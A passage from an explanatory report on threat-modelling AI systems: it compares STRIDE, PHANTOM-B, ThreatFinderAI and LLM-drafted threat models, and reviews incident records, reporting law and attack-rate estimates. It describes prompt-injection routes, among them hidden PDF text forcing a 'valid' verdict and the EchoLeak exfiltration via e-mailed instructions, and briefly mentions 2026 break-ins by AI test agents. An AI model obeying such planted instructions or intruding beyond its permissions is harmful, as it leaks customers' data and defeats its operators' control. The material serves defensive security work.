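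Some academic work also keeps STRIDE's six threat types but gives them new meanings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, reinterprets each letter and applies STRIDE to systems built on language models. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules). Analysts using it also mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram, along the route from incoming data to the model's answer, and list the threats at each one.

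These new meanings weaken the argument a little. If developers have to be told that elevation of privilege now includes jailbreaking, they find the threat through the new definition, and the old checklist only provides a heading for it. Shostack concedes that STRIDE may miss threats unique to language models. He recommends using it on the whole system and a second list, PHANTOM-B, on the parts that call a language model. The questions below adapt PHANTOM-B's eight prompts to the e-mail system.

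| PHANTOM-B prompt | Question for the e-mail system |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could a sentence in a PDF make the model do? |
| Hallucination | What happens if a report contains an invented sales figure? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we expecting the model to obey "never reveal other customers' data" as an employee would? |
| Non-explainability | Could we explain to a customer how a figure got into the report? |
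| Training issues | Could bad data in the supplier's training set affect our reports? |
| Over-reliance | Does anyone compare the figures with the source? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we also done the ordinary work on passwords and permissions? |
| Biases | Does the model treat some customers' markets differently without good reason? |

Several of the eight items on Shostack's list are not attacks, so a team short of time could leave bias for a later meeting. The list has no mitigations, and Shostack did not write it for teams that train their own models. He intends the items as prompts, not categories, so nobody has to decide which one a threat belongs under.

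In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack claims a team can apply the list to any such system in under an hour. According to *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), he developed the list on his own firm's projects and then with large cloud companies and banks. He has not published a test of it, and his firm sells threat modelling courses.

### The case for methods made for AI

Traditional threat modelling developed around software with known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable ways of failing. Microsoft points out that many of these assumptions fail for AI systems, especially agents, which take several steps towards a goal and can use tools.

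Much recent work on new methods concerns agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which analyses an agent that monitors a computer network, argues that neither STRIDE nor PASTA can handle an agent's memory, perception and planning. PASTA is an older method that starts from attackers' goals and assumes that those goals and the data flows stay fixed. The paper's alternative, MAESTRO, takes analysts through layers such as input, memory, reasoning, planning and action. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on agents, and uses AI models to predict threats from a picture of the system.

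A defender of STRIDE could reply that an agent's memory is a data store, so planting a false entry in it is tampering. Another 2025 paper with the same main title, *Securing Agentic AI*, partly supports this reply. It proposes five areas in which agents are vulnerable, together called ATFAA, and assigns each threat to one of these areas and to a STRIDE type. The threats come from published work and theoretical analysis, not from experiments.

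But fitting a known threat under a STRIDE heading doesn't show that the heading would have helped anyone find it. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give similar teams the same AI system, teach all of them about AI attacks, and have some teams use plain STRIDE and others use a new method. The comparisons below fall short of that in different ways.

### Three AI methods applied to the e-mail system

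Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose their three methods by searching the research database Scopus in June 2025. They found 337 papers, kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 8 after reading the full texts. They wanted methods for generative AI that someone had already tried in a case study. By their account only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study condition to admit a third. (Their text and their table disagree about which of the three lacked a case study.)

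- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible mitigations for each group.
- ADMIn, short for Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input, starts from the attacks and sorts them by those three targets.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and its software suggests threats to them.

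The STRIDE-AI that Mauri and Damiani published in 2021 shares only its name with the 2026 framework. The 2021 method covers a machine learning system from data collection through training to deployment. The analyst works out how each asset could fail, then derives threats from the security property that each failure would violate. The method was designed for conventional machine learning, so it suits a company that trains a fraud detector better than one that calls a hosted language model.

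The researchers applied each method to the four AI-assisted processes and their flows, then matched the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. For ThreatFinderAI, they had to redraw the system in the tool's own notation and translate the results back. One OWASP category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (numerical representations of text), did not apply. The table shows in which of the other nine categories each method identified a threat.

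| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
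| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| Categories reached | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The leak through the PDF's title requires both improper output handling and excessive agency, and none of the three methods pointed to either. Improper output handling means passing a model's answer to the next component without checking it, which is how an instruction in the title would get into a customer's record. Excessive agency means giving a model more access or freedom than it needs, for example by letting the report-writing model search every customer's records. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI did flag prompt injection in report generation, so a good facilitator could have continued from there.

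"None" in the table partly reflects the researchers' caution, since they left a category empty whenever the match was unclear. They were less strict about data poisoning in the AI-as-a-Service framework, which does not list that attack explicitly, because they could derive it from tampering. Another analyst might have derived prompt injection the same way.

The comparison shows that a method labelled "for AI" may not cover even the best-known AI attack. It can't show that AI-specific methods do better than plain STRIDE, because it covers only one system and didn't include plain STRIDE. It also leaves out PHANTOM-B, which appeared after its search.

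The developers' ratings are harder to interpret because all seven developers had only read about the methods. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven questions, including the effort it would take. They rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and for revealing threats they would have missed. Yet only ADMIn had found prompt injection, which the developers named among the most valuable threats.

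Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because the firm doesn't build models, which made one of ADMIn's three targets less relevant, and because the other two methods describe threats in more detail. Such ratings may predict whether developers will agree to use a method, but they are poor evidence of which threats it misses.

### How ThreatFinderAI turns a diagram into threats

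von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, explain the tool's seven steps and try them on a legal advice company. The company wanted a language model to draft objection letters, using customer data it already stored in the cloud.

1. The team states what it most wants to protect. The company chose the confidentiality of customer data.
2. Someone draws the system with the tool's 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol has a hidden label that identifies the type of asset.
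3. The software reads the labels and lists the assets. It found ten, and showed the four that were relevant to confidentiality.
4. The software looks up each type of asset in a threat catalogue. The tool includes MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For customer information, it suggested six threats from the OWASP source.
5. The user discards threats that don't apply. The company would not train a model on its customers' data, so it removed the threats to model development. Three were left: sensitive data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the existing customer database.
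6. The software suggests mitigations. The company settled on removing personal details before they reach the model, logging inputs and outputs, and having a person check each letter.
7. Experts estimate how often each remaining risk might occur and what it would cost, and the software simulates the possible losses 100,000 times.

The lookup depends on the diagram, so the software suggests no threats to the prompt if nobody draws it. The choice in the first step can also hide a threat. The company looked up threats to its customer information but not to its case files, which came from an outside service and seemed less critical. It later considered the risk of a legal dispute if copyrighted text from the files ended up in a letter. But a file from outside can also contain hidden instructions, and prompt injection is not among the three threats that remained.

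The loss estimates also look more exact than they are. The experts expected to lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Multiplying the midpoints gives 750,000 francs, but the simulation's middle result was about 1.8 million, and von der Assen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tested ThreatFinderAI with users. Two cybersecurity experts, an AI security expert and a data scientist first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and listed 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom reported any cybersecurity knowledge, then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool.

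The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats. The four were the two data scientists, one of the two software graduates and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets. The seven gave scores between 45 and 85 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 62.

This is encouraging for teams without a security specialist, but the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. A participant with a complete diagram could therefore find every relevant threat by accepting every suggestion. The researchers don't report how many irrelevant threats people accepted, and they had no comparison group working without the tool.

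### How language models draft a threat model

A catalogue tool can only suggest threats that someone has entered, whereas a language model can write threat descriptions for the particular system and can start from documents the team already has.

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting tool at JPMorgan Chase. The user uploads an architecture diagram or a written description of the system. Following a series of prompts, a language model describes the system in detail, then produces a shorter description, a list of the features that matter most for security and a list of components to analyse. The user can correct the text along the way.

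The user then chooses a role for the model, such as threat modeller or cloud security analyst. The model lists possible attacks, and separate prompts assign each attack a STRIDE type and the property it threatens. The bank's threat modellers put their knowledge into the prompts, rather than having Auspex search a catalogue while it works. The bank keeps the full prompts secret.

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a threat-modelling tool for software that contains language models. The tool would use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The database would hold design documents and earlier threat models, and the tool would draw its threats from sources such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list.

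ThreMoLIA would then check whether the draft has the right format and changes sensibly when the input changes. To give an invented example, adding a web search tool to the e-mail system should add threats without removing the one about PDFs. The user would see the result of these checks as a health score.

The plan also has the tool regenerate the threat model when someone adds a component, which would save work each time something triggers a review. Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that too much retrieved text can bury an important detail, and that language models tend to be biased towards text written by other language models. If the database is full of old drafts, their mistakes could therefore be repeated in new threat models.

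When they published the plan, they had only tried ChatGPT-3.5 on a simple system, without the database. It asked which catalogue to use and whether to analyse the whole system or one component.

### How accurate the drafts are

The project reported a larger test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of two applications deliberately built with security flaws to ThreMoLIA. An expert then counted how many of the known flaws matched at least one threat in the draft, a measure similar to recall.

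With its best settings, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%). Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates threats from STRIDE rules, covered 39 (56%). ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in an AI customer support feature, and Microsoft's tool covered none. ThreMoLIA's language model also did better on the 60 ordinary flaws, covering 55 compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool.

These results show that a STRIDE tool can miss AI-specific threats completely, but people using STRIDE may still catch them, since a person can learn about prompt injection. ThreMoLIA's developers ran the test themselves and did not measure precision. The 93% comes from combining the drafts from two settings for the larger application. Together the drafts covered 58 of 63 flaws, while the better setting alone covered 54. Adding more documentation to the prompt did not reliably help, as the setting with the most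 documentation covered only 52.

Both applications are public, so the training data for GPT-5, the model ThreMoLIA used in this test, may have included their flaws. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but GPT-5 could still have recognised them from their diagrams. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, warns that many security tests risk mistaking memorisation for understanding.

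Crossman and colleagues measured precision, roughly the opposite of what Adamov and colleagues measured. Eight of the bank's experts each checked a draft for a system they had previously analysed by hand. They marked 85 of the 246 threats as false positives, which gives a precision of 65%. The researchers could not measure recall because the experts' own threat models followed no common standard and so could not be used as an answer key.

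The students in Scandariato and colleagues' course wrote short lists of threats that were mostly correct, with a precision of about 80% and a recall of about a third. Language models seem to fail differently, by writing long lists with more errors, although the systems and judges were too different for a direct comparison.

Two other studies are less favourable. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compares the output of three language models with 745 known threats to 24 systems. The models sped up the work and found some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models was 72% accurate at classifying threats to mobile networks by STRIDE type. That test matters less here, because a team can still deal with a threat that has been assigned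 the wrong type.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software. The only AI-specific part with a score is the set of ten flaws in the customer support feature. Many of the models are also old now. The time savings are uncertain too. Crossman and colleagues say Auspex takes minutes and a manual process takes weeks or months, but they did not time either in their evaluation, and the minutes do not include checking. An Auspex draft has about 31 threats on average, so checking each for two minutes would add about an hour.

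### Whether a team without experts can check a draft

Drafting tools appeal most to teams that lack expertise, but such teams may not recognise a bad draft. A post on Shostack + Friends Blog criticises a threat model generated by a language model for being "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Shostack also describes a student who called a diagram generated by a language model "pretty good", even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

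These are anecdotes from someone who sells training, but some mistakes are easier to notice than others. The table shows four problems in an invented draft for the e-mail system.

| In the draft | What is wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals the model from the firm's server | The firm has no copy of the model | The administrator of the Azure account |
| Someone changes a PDF on its way to the firm, so encrypt the connection | Encryption doesn't help when the attacker wrote the PDF | Someone who knows about prompt injection |
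| Hidden text makes the model return "valid", so tell the model to ignore instructions in PDFs | The attacker's text still enters the prompt and may still work | Someone who knows how unreliable such instructions are |
| Nothing about the PDF's title | The draft misses the route to the report-writing model | People who trace the title through the system together |

Developers can remove many false threats themselves, because they know what the system contains. They are less likely to spot a weak mitigation, and nothing in the draft prompts them to look for a missing threat. So a draft can replace some of the knowledge needed to list attacks, but the team still needs someone who can judge the mitigations and look for missing threats. Crossman and colleagues had only experts check the drafts, so their results don't show how a team without experts would manage.

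*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of workshop slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, suggests that a good entry should fit the particular system, explain why the threat matters, and identify the design flaw along with a mitigation. A team can use these criteria as a first filter without knowing much about AI, but a language model can write a false threat that meets all of them.

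It may also help if the developers follow a request through the diagram and list the threats they find before they see the tool's draft. That way they can't simply agree with the draft, and any threat that appears on only one of the two lists deserves discussion. Nobody has tested this with AI systems. There is better evidence for running the tool twice and combining the results. In Adamov and colleagues' test, the combined draft identified more flaws than either draft alone, but combining drafts also gives the team more threats to check.

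### Matching the choice to the team and the system

*Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, bases its advice on whether a team trains a language model, runs one it downloaded, or calls one over the internet. It recommends a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for teams that train models, and describes MITRE ATLAS as better suited to the others.

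In his later comparison, Shostack rates both as hard to learn and hard to use. He rates the OWASP Top 10 as easy to learn and moderately hard to use, and his own PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use but low in detail. No study supports these ratings, though the sizes of the lists make them plausible. When Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted, ATLAS had 58 attack techniques, only six of them specific to language models.

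A large company may need more than one approach. In the interview with Help Net Security, Naor Penso recommends grouping AI systems by what they do, how sensitive their data is and how much harm a failure could cause. An internal tool that suggests meeting titles doesn't need the same analysis as a system that writes to customers.

Small firms also have fewer tools to choose from. ThreatFinderAI is free and its code is public. It keeps the diagram in the user's browser, which matters because a detailed diagram would help an attacker. PHANTOM-B is also free. JPMorgan Chase keeps its prompts secret, and as of May 2026 ThreMoLIA's developers planned to release it but had not yet done so. A firm could ask an ordinary chatbot for a draft, but the results above come from tools with much more careful prompts or added documents.

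The e-mail firm fits the first row of the table below, and should add the checks in the last row.

| Team and its knowledge of AI | System | Reasonable starting point | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little knowledge | Calls a supplier's model | STRIDE for the whole system, then PHANTOM-B or the OWASP Top 10 for the AI parts, with an expert at the first session | Mostly judgement. Tests on one firm's system and two applications show that STRIDE-based lists can miss prompt injection or other AI flaws |
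| Small, some data science but no security | Has several AI components | ThreatFinderAI, with a security specialist reviewing the result | Weak evidence from seven users and one system |
| Medium or large, security staff new to AI | Runs a downloaded model | STRIDE, with MITRE ATLAS for details of particular attacks | Shostack's opinion |
| Any size, strong knowledge | Trains its own models | Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI or ADMIn, then the Berryville analysis where more detail is needed | The developers' own case studies, and Shostack's opinion |
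| Any size | AI agent with tools or memory | STRIDE, then ATFAA or MAESTRO for further ideas, and a list of everything the agent can read or change | Argument only |
| Large, with experts to check drafts | Many similar systems | A draft from a language model before each session | Some evidence on quality, from eight banking systems and two test applications. None on total time saved |
| Any size | Depends on an outside model | Separate questions about the supplier, unchecked outputs and excessive access | Evidence from one system, where three AI methods missed all of these |

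## Identifying likely attacks when few are on record

A catalogue or a drafting tool can list dozens of threats to a team's system, but neither shows which ones an attacker is likely to try. The team needs threat intelligence to judge that, and public incident collections provide less of it than their size suggests. One public monitor of AI incidents has more than 16,000 entries, but most entries in such collections don't describe attacks on AI systems. Many real attacks probably never reach a database.

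### Four kinds of record

People cite four kinds of record as evidence that attackers target AI systems.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack | The attack works under the researchers' conditions | Whether a real attacker would have the same access, or any reason to try |
| Disclosed vulnerability | Somebody found a weakness in a product and reported it | Whether an attacker found it first |
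| Attack on an AI system in use | An attacker tried this and did harm | How many similar attacks nobody noticed or reported |
| Crime committed with AI | Criminals find AI useful, for example for faking voices or writing malicious software | Whether they attack AI systems at all |

Records of attacks on deployed AI systems are the only direct evidence of how often such attacks happen, and even they give only a minimum. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents don't count as such attacks, because the AI systems were the intruders.

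Researchers sometimes count different kinds of attack together. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed what they call 89 real-world attack scenarios, although their breakdown adds up to 88, with 15 from MITRE ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. They found that attackers often targeted convolutional neural networks, a type of model used mainly for images. Because the sources are mixed, this finding could reflect academics' choice of targets at the time as much as criminals' choices.

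### What the databases contain

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), and later updated the collections' sizes to July 2026. The table gives three of the nine. Its last row covers CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public list of security flaws in products. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted the AI-related CVE entries for TrendAI, a company that sells security products.

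| Collection | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 entries | Harm and hazards involving any kind of AI, mostly from news reports |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 entries | Failures and harm of many kinds, submitted by journalists, researchers and the public |
| MITRE ATLAS | 31 case studies | Attacks on AI systems and with AI, from news reports and research papers |
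| CVE entries related to AI | 6,086 from 2018 to 2025, by TrendAI's count | Flaws in AI software and hardware |

The number for ATLAS may be too low, because Bieringer and colleagues cite the site as they saw it in June 2024.

The large collections of AI incidents contain few attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 47 AI companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Security attacks and models that lacked capability or robustness together made up 29%, so attacks alone made up less.

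The CVE count has a different problem. Each entry records a reported flaw, so the count rises when researchers look harder. AI-related entries jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 because Google audited its own machine learning software, TensorFlow. In 2025 there were 2,130, up 34.6% on the year before. Girnus and colleagues interpret a shift towards flaws in AI applications as a sign that attackers are targeting AI as it comes into everyday use. This may be true, but their data cover only the flaws that people disclosed.

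About half of the 6,086 entries concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, and only 363 concern AI agents. TrendAI used a keyword filter and a language model to decide which flaws were related to AI, so another analyst could arrive at a very different total. The report also mislabels one of its headline figures. It gives 26.2% as the share of serious flaws among those with a severity score, but that is the share among all entries. The share among scored flaws, calculated from the report's own numbers, is 48.9%.

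The firm with the e-mail system can use CVE entries to decide which software to update. These entries will not help the firm assess the hidden sentence in the PDF, because a flaw in a firm's own custom-built system would not normally get an entry.

### Why attacks go unrecorded

Some attacks go unnoticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists model theft, manipulated inputs and attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents that organisations have no clear way to detect or trace to an attacker. Existing procedures are better suited to data leaks, so the e-mail firm would be more likely to record a leak of customers' figures than a false figure in a report.

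Even asking people how well they would detect an attack has produced little. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked AI practitioners to estimate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice one. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested guessing, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

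Companies that do notice an attack have reasons not to report it. A useful report describes the system, its defences and how they failed, and those details could help the next attacker and embarrass the company. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined published cases with new ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents. Published reports often left out crucial information about the company and its AI application, so the researchers could not thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives.

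People also disagree about what counts as an attack on AI. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the survey of 139 practitioners from 2022, included a question about whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Of the 24 who said yes:

- 5 described an attack on machine learning, either evasion or data poisoning;
- 6 described data breaches that probably had nothing to do with the model;
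- 4 described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to produce cryptocurrency;
- 9 gave no description or one too vague to classify.

Even the five participants' accounts are doubtful. Two described errors in how self-driving vehicles recognised images and weren't sure anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases involved training-data labellers who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A figure of 17% would therefore have greatly overstated the share of participants who had seen an AI-specific attack, and 4% may be too low because of the vague answers.

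People outside an AI company may have nowhere to report a weakness. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for such reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, and these vendors accepted reports of prompt injection more consistently than reports of jailbreaking. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw. But researchers may not report a flaw if they can't tell whether the vendor wants to hear about it.

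### Forms for describing an incident

Better incident report forms could at least make the recorded cases comparable. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

A leak of customers' figures would probably count under this definition. A false "valid" status caused by the hidden sentence probably would not count if an employee corrected it an hour later. The e-mail firm should still record such near misses for its own use, because they show that the attack works.

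The researchers developed their form from calls with twelve experts in 2024. The form describes the vulnerability separately from the incident, because a vulnerability can cause several incidents and an incident can require more than one vulnerability. The leak through the PDF's title, for example, requires both an unchecked title and a model with access to too many records. The vulnerability part covers the model, its intended use and the origin of its data, weights and code. The incident part covers who had access to what, which defences were in place, whether the attacker acted on purpose and what harm followed.

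In one test, three of the researchers separately used the form to describe five incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that people share by the number that any of them used. Most of the disagreement concerned harm. ChatGPT agreed less with the human coders, at about 0.55. Five incidents are too few to show how the form would perform in ordinary companies, especially as its designers did the coding. Early users also found the form bureaucratic, because it asked for information they did not have or did not want to share.

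ETSI selected the form in late 2025 as the basis for a reporting standard. The form does not yet cover agents or systems with several AI models, such as the e-mail system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose extra fields for incidents involving agents. The e-mail system follows a fixed workflow and may not be an agent, but many of the fields suit it because an attack can pass through several steps. The table applies some of these fields to the leak.

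| Proposed field | What the e-mail firm would record |
|---|---|
| Message histories | The full prompts, including all text extracted from the PDF |
| Data provenance | Who sent the PDF, and when |
| Data reads and writes | That the system copied the title into a customer's record, and which records the report-writing model opened later |
| Theoretical and effective autonomy | Whether an employee had to approve the report, and whether anyone actually read it |
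| Available tools and effective tool use | Which searches the model could make, and which it made |
| Agent identity | The account and permissions the model used to open the records |
| Communication logs | What each step passed to the next |

The firm can fill in such a form only if it has already saved the information. Manipulated text may exist only while the model is working, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the model's full input where nobody can alter it. But a log of full prompts would contain every customer's figures. It adds another data store to the threat model's diagram, and an attacker might prefer it to the original records.

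Reporting attacks can also do harm. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a system just to force its owner to disclose confidential information in a report. An attacker who knows the reporting form could also design an attack that its fields would not capture.

### Reporting duties and sharing schemes

Laws may produce more records, but slowly and mainly about serious harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. It is hard to predict how many reports the article will produce before then.

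Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU considers a model to have systemic risk if its failures could cause damage on a very large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out what the incident reports should contain, such as the affected models and the root causes.

A break-in triggers Article 73 only if it causes harm of a kind the Act lists, so a serious weakness that somebody finds and fixes in time falls outside it. The Act also requires organisations to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but if an attacker slowly plants false data over a longer period, the early logs may be gone by the time anyone notices.

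The e-mail firm probably has no duty under either article. Its supplier may have one, but the firm would benefit only if the authorities or the supplier passed the information on.

Voluntary schemes could fill part of the gap, and MITRE has set up one for sharing reports of AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues describe it as similar to their own proposal but less detailed on a system's purpose, supply chain and existing defences. Pustozerova and colleagues add that MITRE's scheme does not cover the particular features of agents.

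The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would circulate threat information among operators of critical infrastructure, so a small firm that writes market reports would probably not be among the first to benefit.

In aviation, people can report mistakes without expecting punishment. EU rules provide for both mandatory and voluntary reports, require identifying details to be removed, and protect the people who report. AI companies may find this harder to copy, because a detailed description of an unusual AI system can identify its owner even if the owner isn't named.

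### What laboratory attacks assume

A team with few incidents to learn from may turn to published research on attacks. A survey by Grosse and colleagues shows why the team should check the conditions a paper assumes before reading its results. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, 201 of whom completed the whole questionnaire, and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers.

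| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker changes 10% to 30% of the training data | Fewer than 11% took that much of their data from public sources. About 20% took less than 10%, and 30% took none |
| Evasion without access to the model | 8 of 11 papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Model extraction | 25 of 40 papers needed 100 to 100,000 queries | About 12% set a limit in that range |

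A query here means one input that an outsider sends to the model. More than a third of the practitioners allowed no queries and another 16% allowed fewer than 100, but 16% set no limit. Researchers had mostly studied the range between these extremes.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 29% of practitioners gave answers of 100 or more queries. For poisoning, the researchers used the share of data that is public to estimate how much an attacker could change. This estimate leaves out changes made by insiders or through stolen accounts, and it may include public sources that are hard to tamper with.

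All six types of attack that Grosse and colleagues studied were possible in at least some of the participants' systems. However, only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which many evasion attacks require. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders noticeably less access. The researchers suggest access may depend on things they did not ask about, such as the business model.

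These percentages don't apply to the e-mail firm, because the six attacks did not include prompt injection and the researchers did not give the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The firm can still make the same comparison by writing down what the attacker had in each published attack and looking for the same access on its own diagram. Copying a model with 1,000 queries would mean e-mailing the firm about 1,000 PDFs, which an employee would probably notice, while the hidden sentence could work with one PDF.

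### What the 2025–2026 record adds

Newer records contain better evidence about attacks of that kind. In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's e-mails and files. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking e-mail containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked a related question, the assistant could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

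Like the e-mail system, this one takes in text from strangers and holds confidential information that the model may be able to reach. EchoLeak shows that the attack can work on a finished product from a company with a large security staff. It doesn't show that criminals use the attack, though descriptions of EchoLeak as a "real-world" exploit are easy to misread that way.

Pustozerova and colleagues also name vulnerabilities in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, and another called Reprompt. By TrendAI's count, CVE entries on AI agents rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Evidence that attacks on language models are feasible has therefore grown quickly, but evidence of how often they happen has not kept up. Pustozerova and colleagues write that AI security research has so far documented relatively few incidents in actual use.

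### Whether attackers bother with AI-specific attacks

Few attacks on AI systems may be on record because attackers have easier options. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly chose phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files), stolen credentials and compromised suppliers over sophisticated attacks on models. If that explains the lack of records, a team would lose little by knowing almost nothing about who attacks AI.

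Other evidence supports part of this view. Many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected came from failing to follow established security and privacy practices. Among the 664 AI-related entries for which Girnus and colleagues found a recorded type of flaw, the most common was cross-site scripting, an old website weakness unrelated to how a model behaves. A small firm should protect its staff's accounts with a second login step before it worries about model extraction.

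But these studies describe attackers who prefer cheap, reliable methods to attacks they have to optimise against a particular model. A sentence hidden in white text in a PDF requires no mathematics and costs almost nothing to send. It resembles phishing in this respect, except that the attacker is trying to trick the model instead of an employee. The studies also predate many of the systems that let a language model search company records, so they can't show what attackers will do now that those systems exist.

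Pustozerova and colleagues point out that rare attacks can also deserve attention because of the damage they do. Attackers' habits are therefore a good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first, but not to leave prompt injection off the list of threats.

### What two years without an incident show

The e-mail firm also has its own record. Suppose it has run the system for 24 months without a known attack. This is only weak evidence that the risk is close to zero, as a simple calculation shows.

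If successful attacks happen at an average rate of r a month, the chance of seeing none in 24 months is e^(−24r). This chance is 5% when 24r is about 3, or when r is about 0.125 attacks a month. Two years without an incident are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 1.5 attacks a year.

If the firm notices only half of the attacks, its 24 months of data are equivalent to 12 months with perfect detection, and the limit doubles to 3 attacks a year. The table shows how the limit changes with the detection rate and the amount of data.

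| Record without a known attack | Highest compatible monthly rate | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, 24 months, notices every attack | 3/24 = 0.125 | 1.5 |
| One firm, 24 months, notices half | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3 |
| One firm, 24 months, notices one in ten | 3/2.4 = 1.25 | 15 |
| 30 similar firms, 24 months each, notice half | 3/360 = 0.008 | 0.1 for each firm |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, a firm would have less than a 5% chance of such a quiet record. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

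- Attacks happen independently of each other. In reality, one published technique can set off many attacks at once.
- The rate stays the same. A new model, a new tool or a more valuable customer could change it.
- The firm knows roughly what share of attacks it notices. It usually doesn't, and the result is very sensitive to this number.
- In the last row, the 30 firms are alike and report honestly. Firms that join a sharing scheme may have better security than others.

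At 1.5 attacks a year, the chance of at least one in the next year would be about 78%. In the earlier invented example, a threat model paid for itself if it lowered the chance of a leak by more than 3 percentage points. Two quiet years can't rule out a risk many times larger than that. The last row also shows that 30 firms in a sharing scheme could learn in two years what one firm could not learn in decades.

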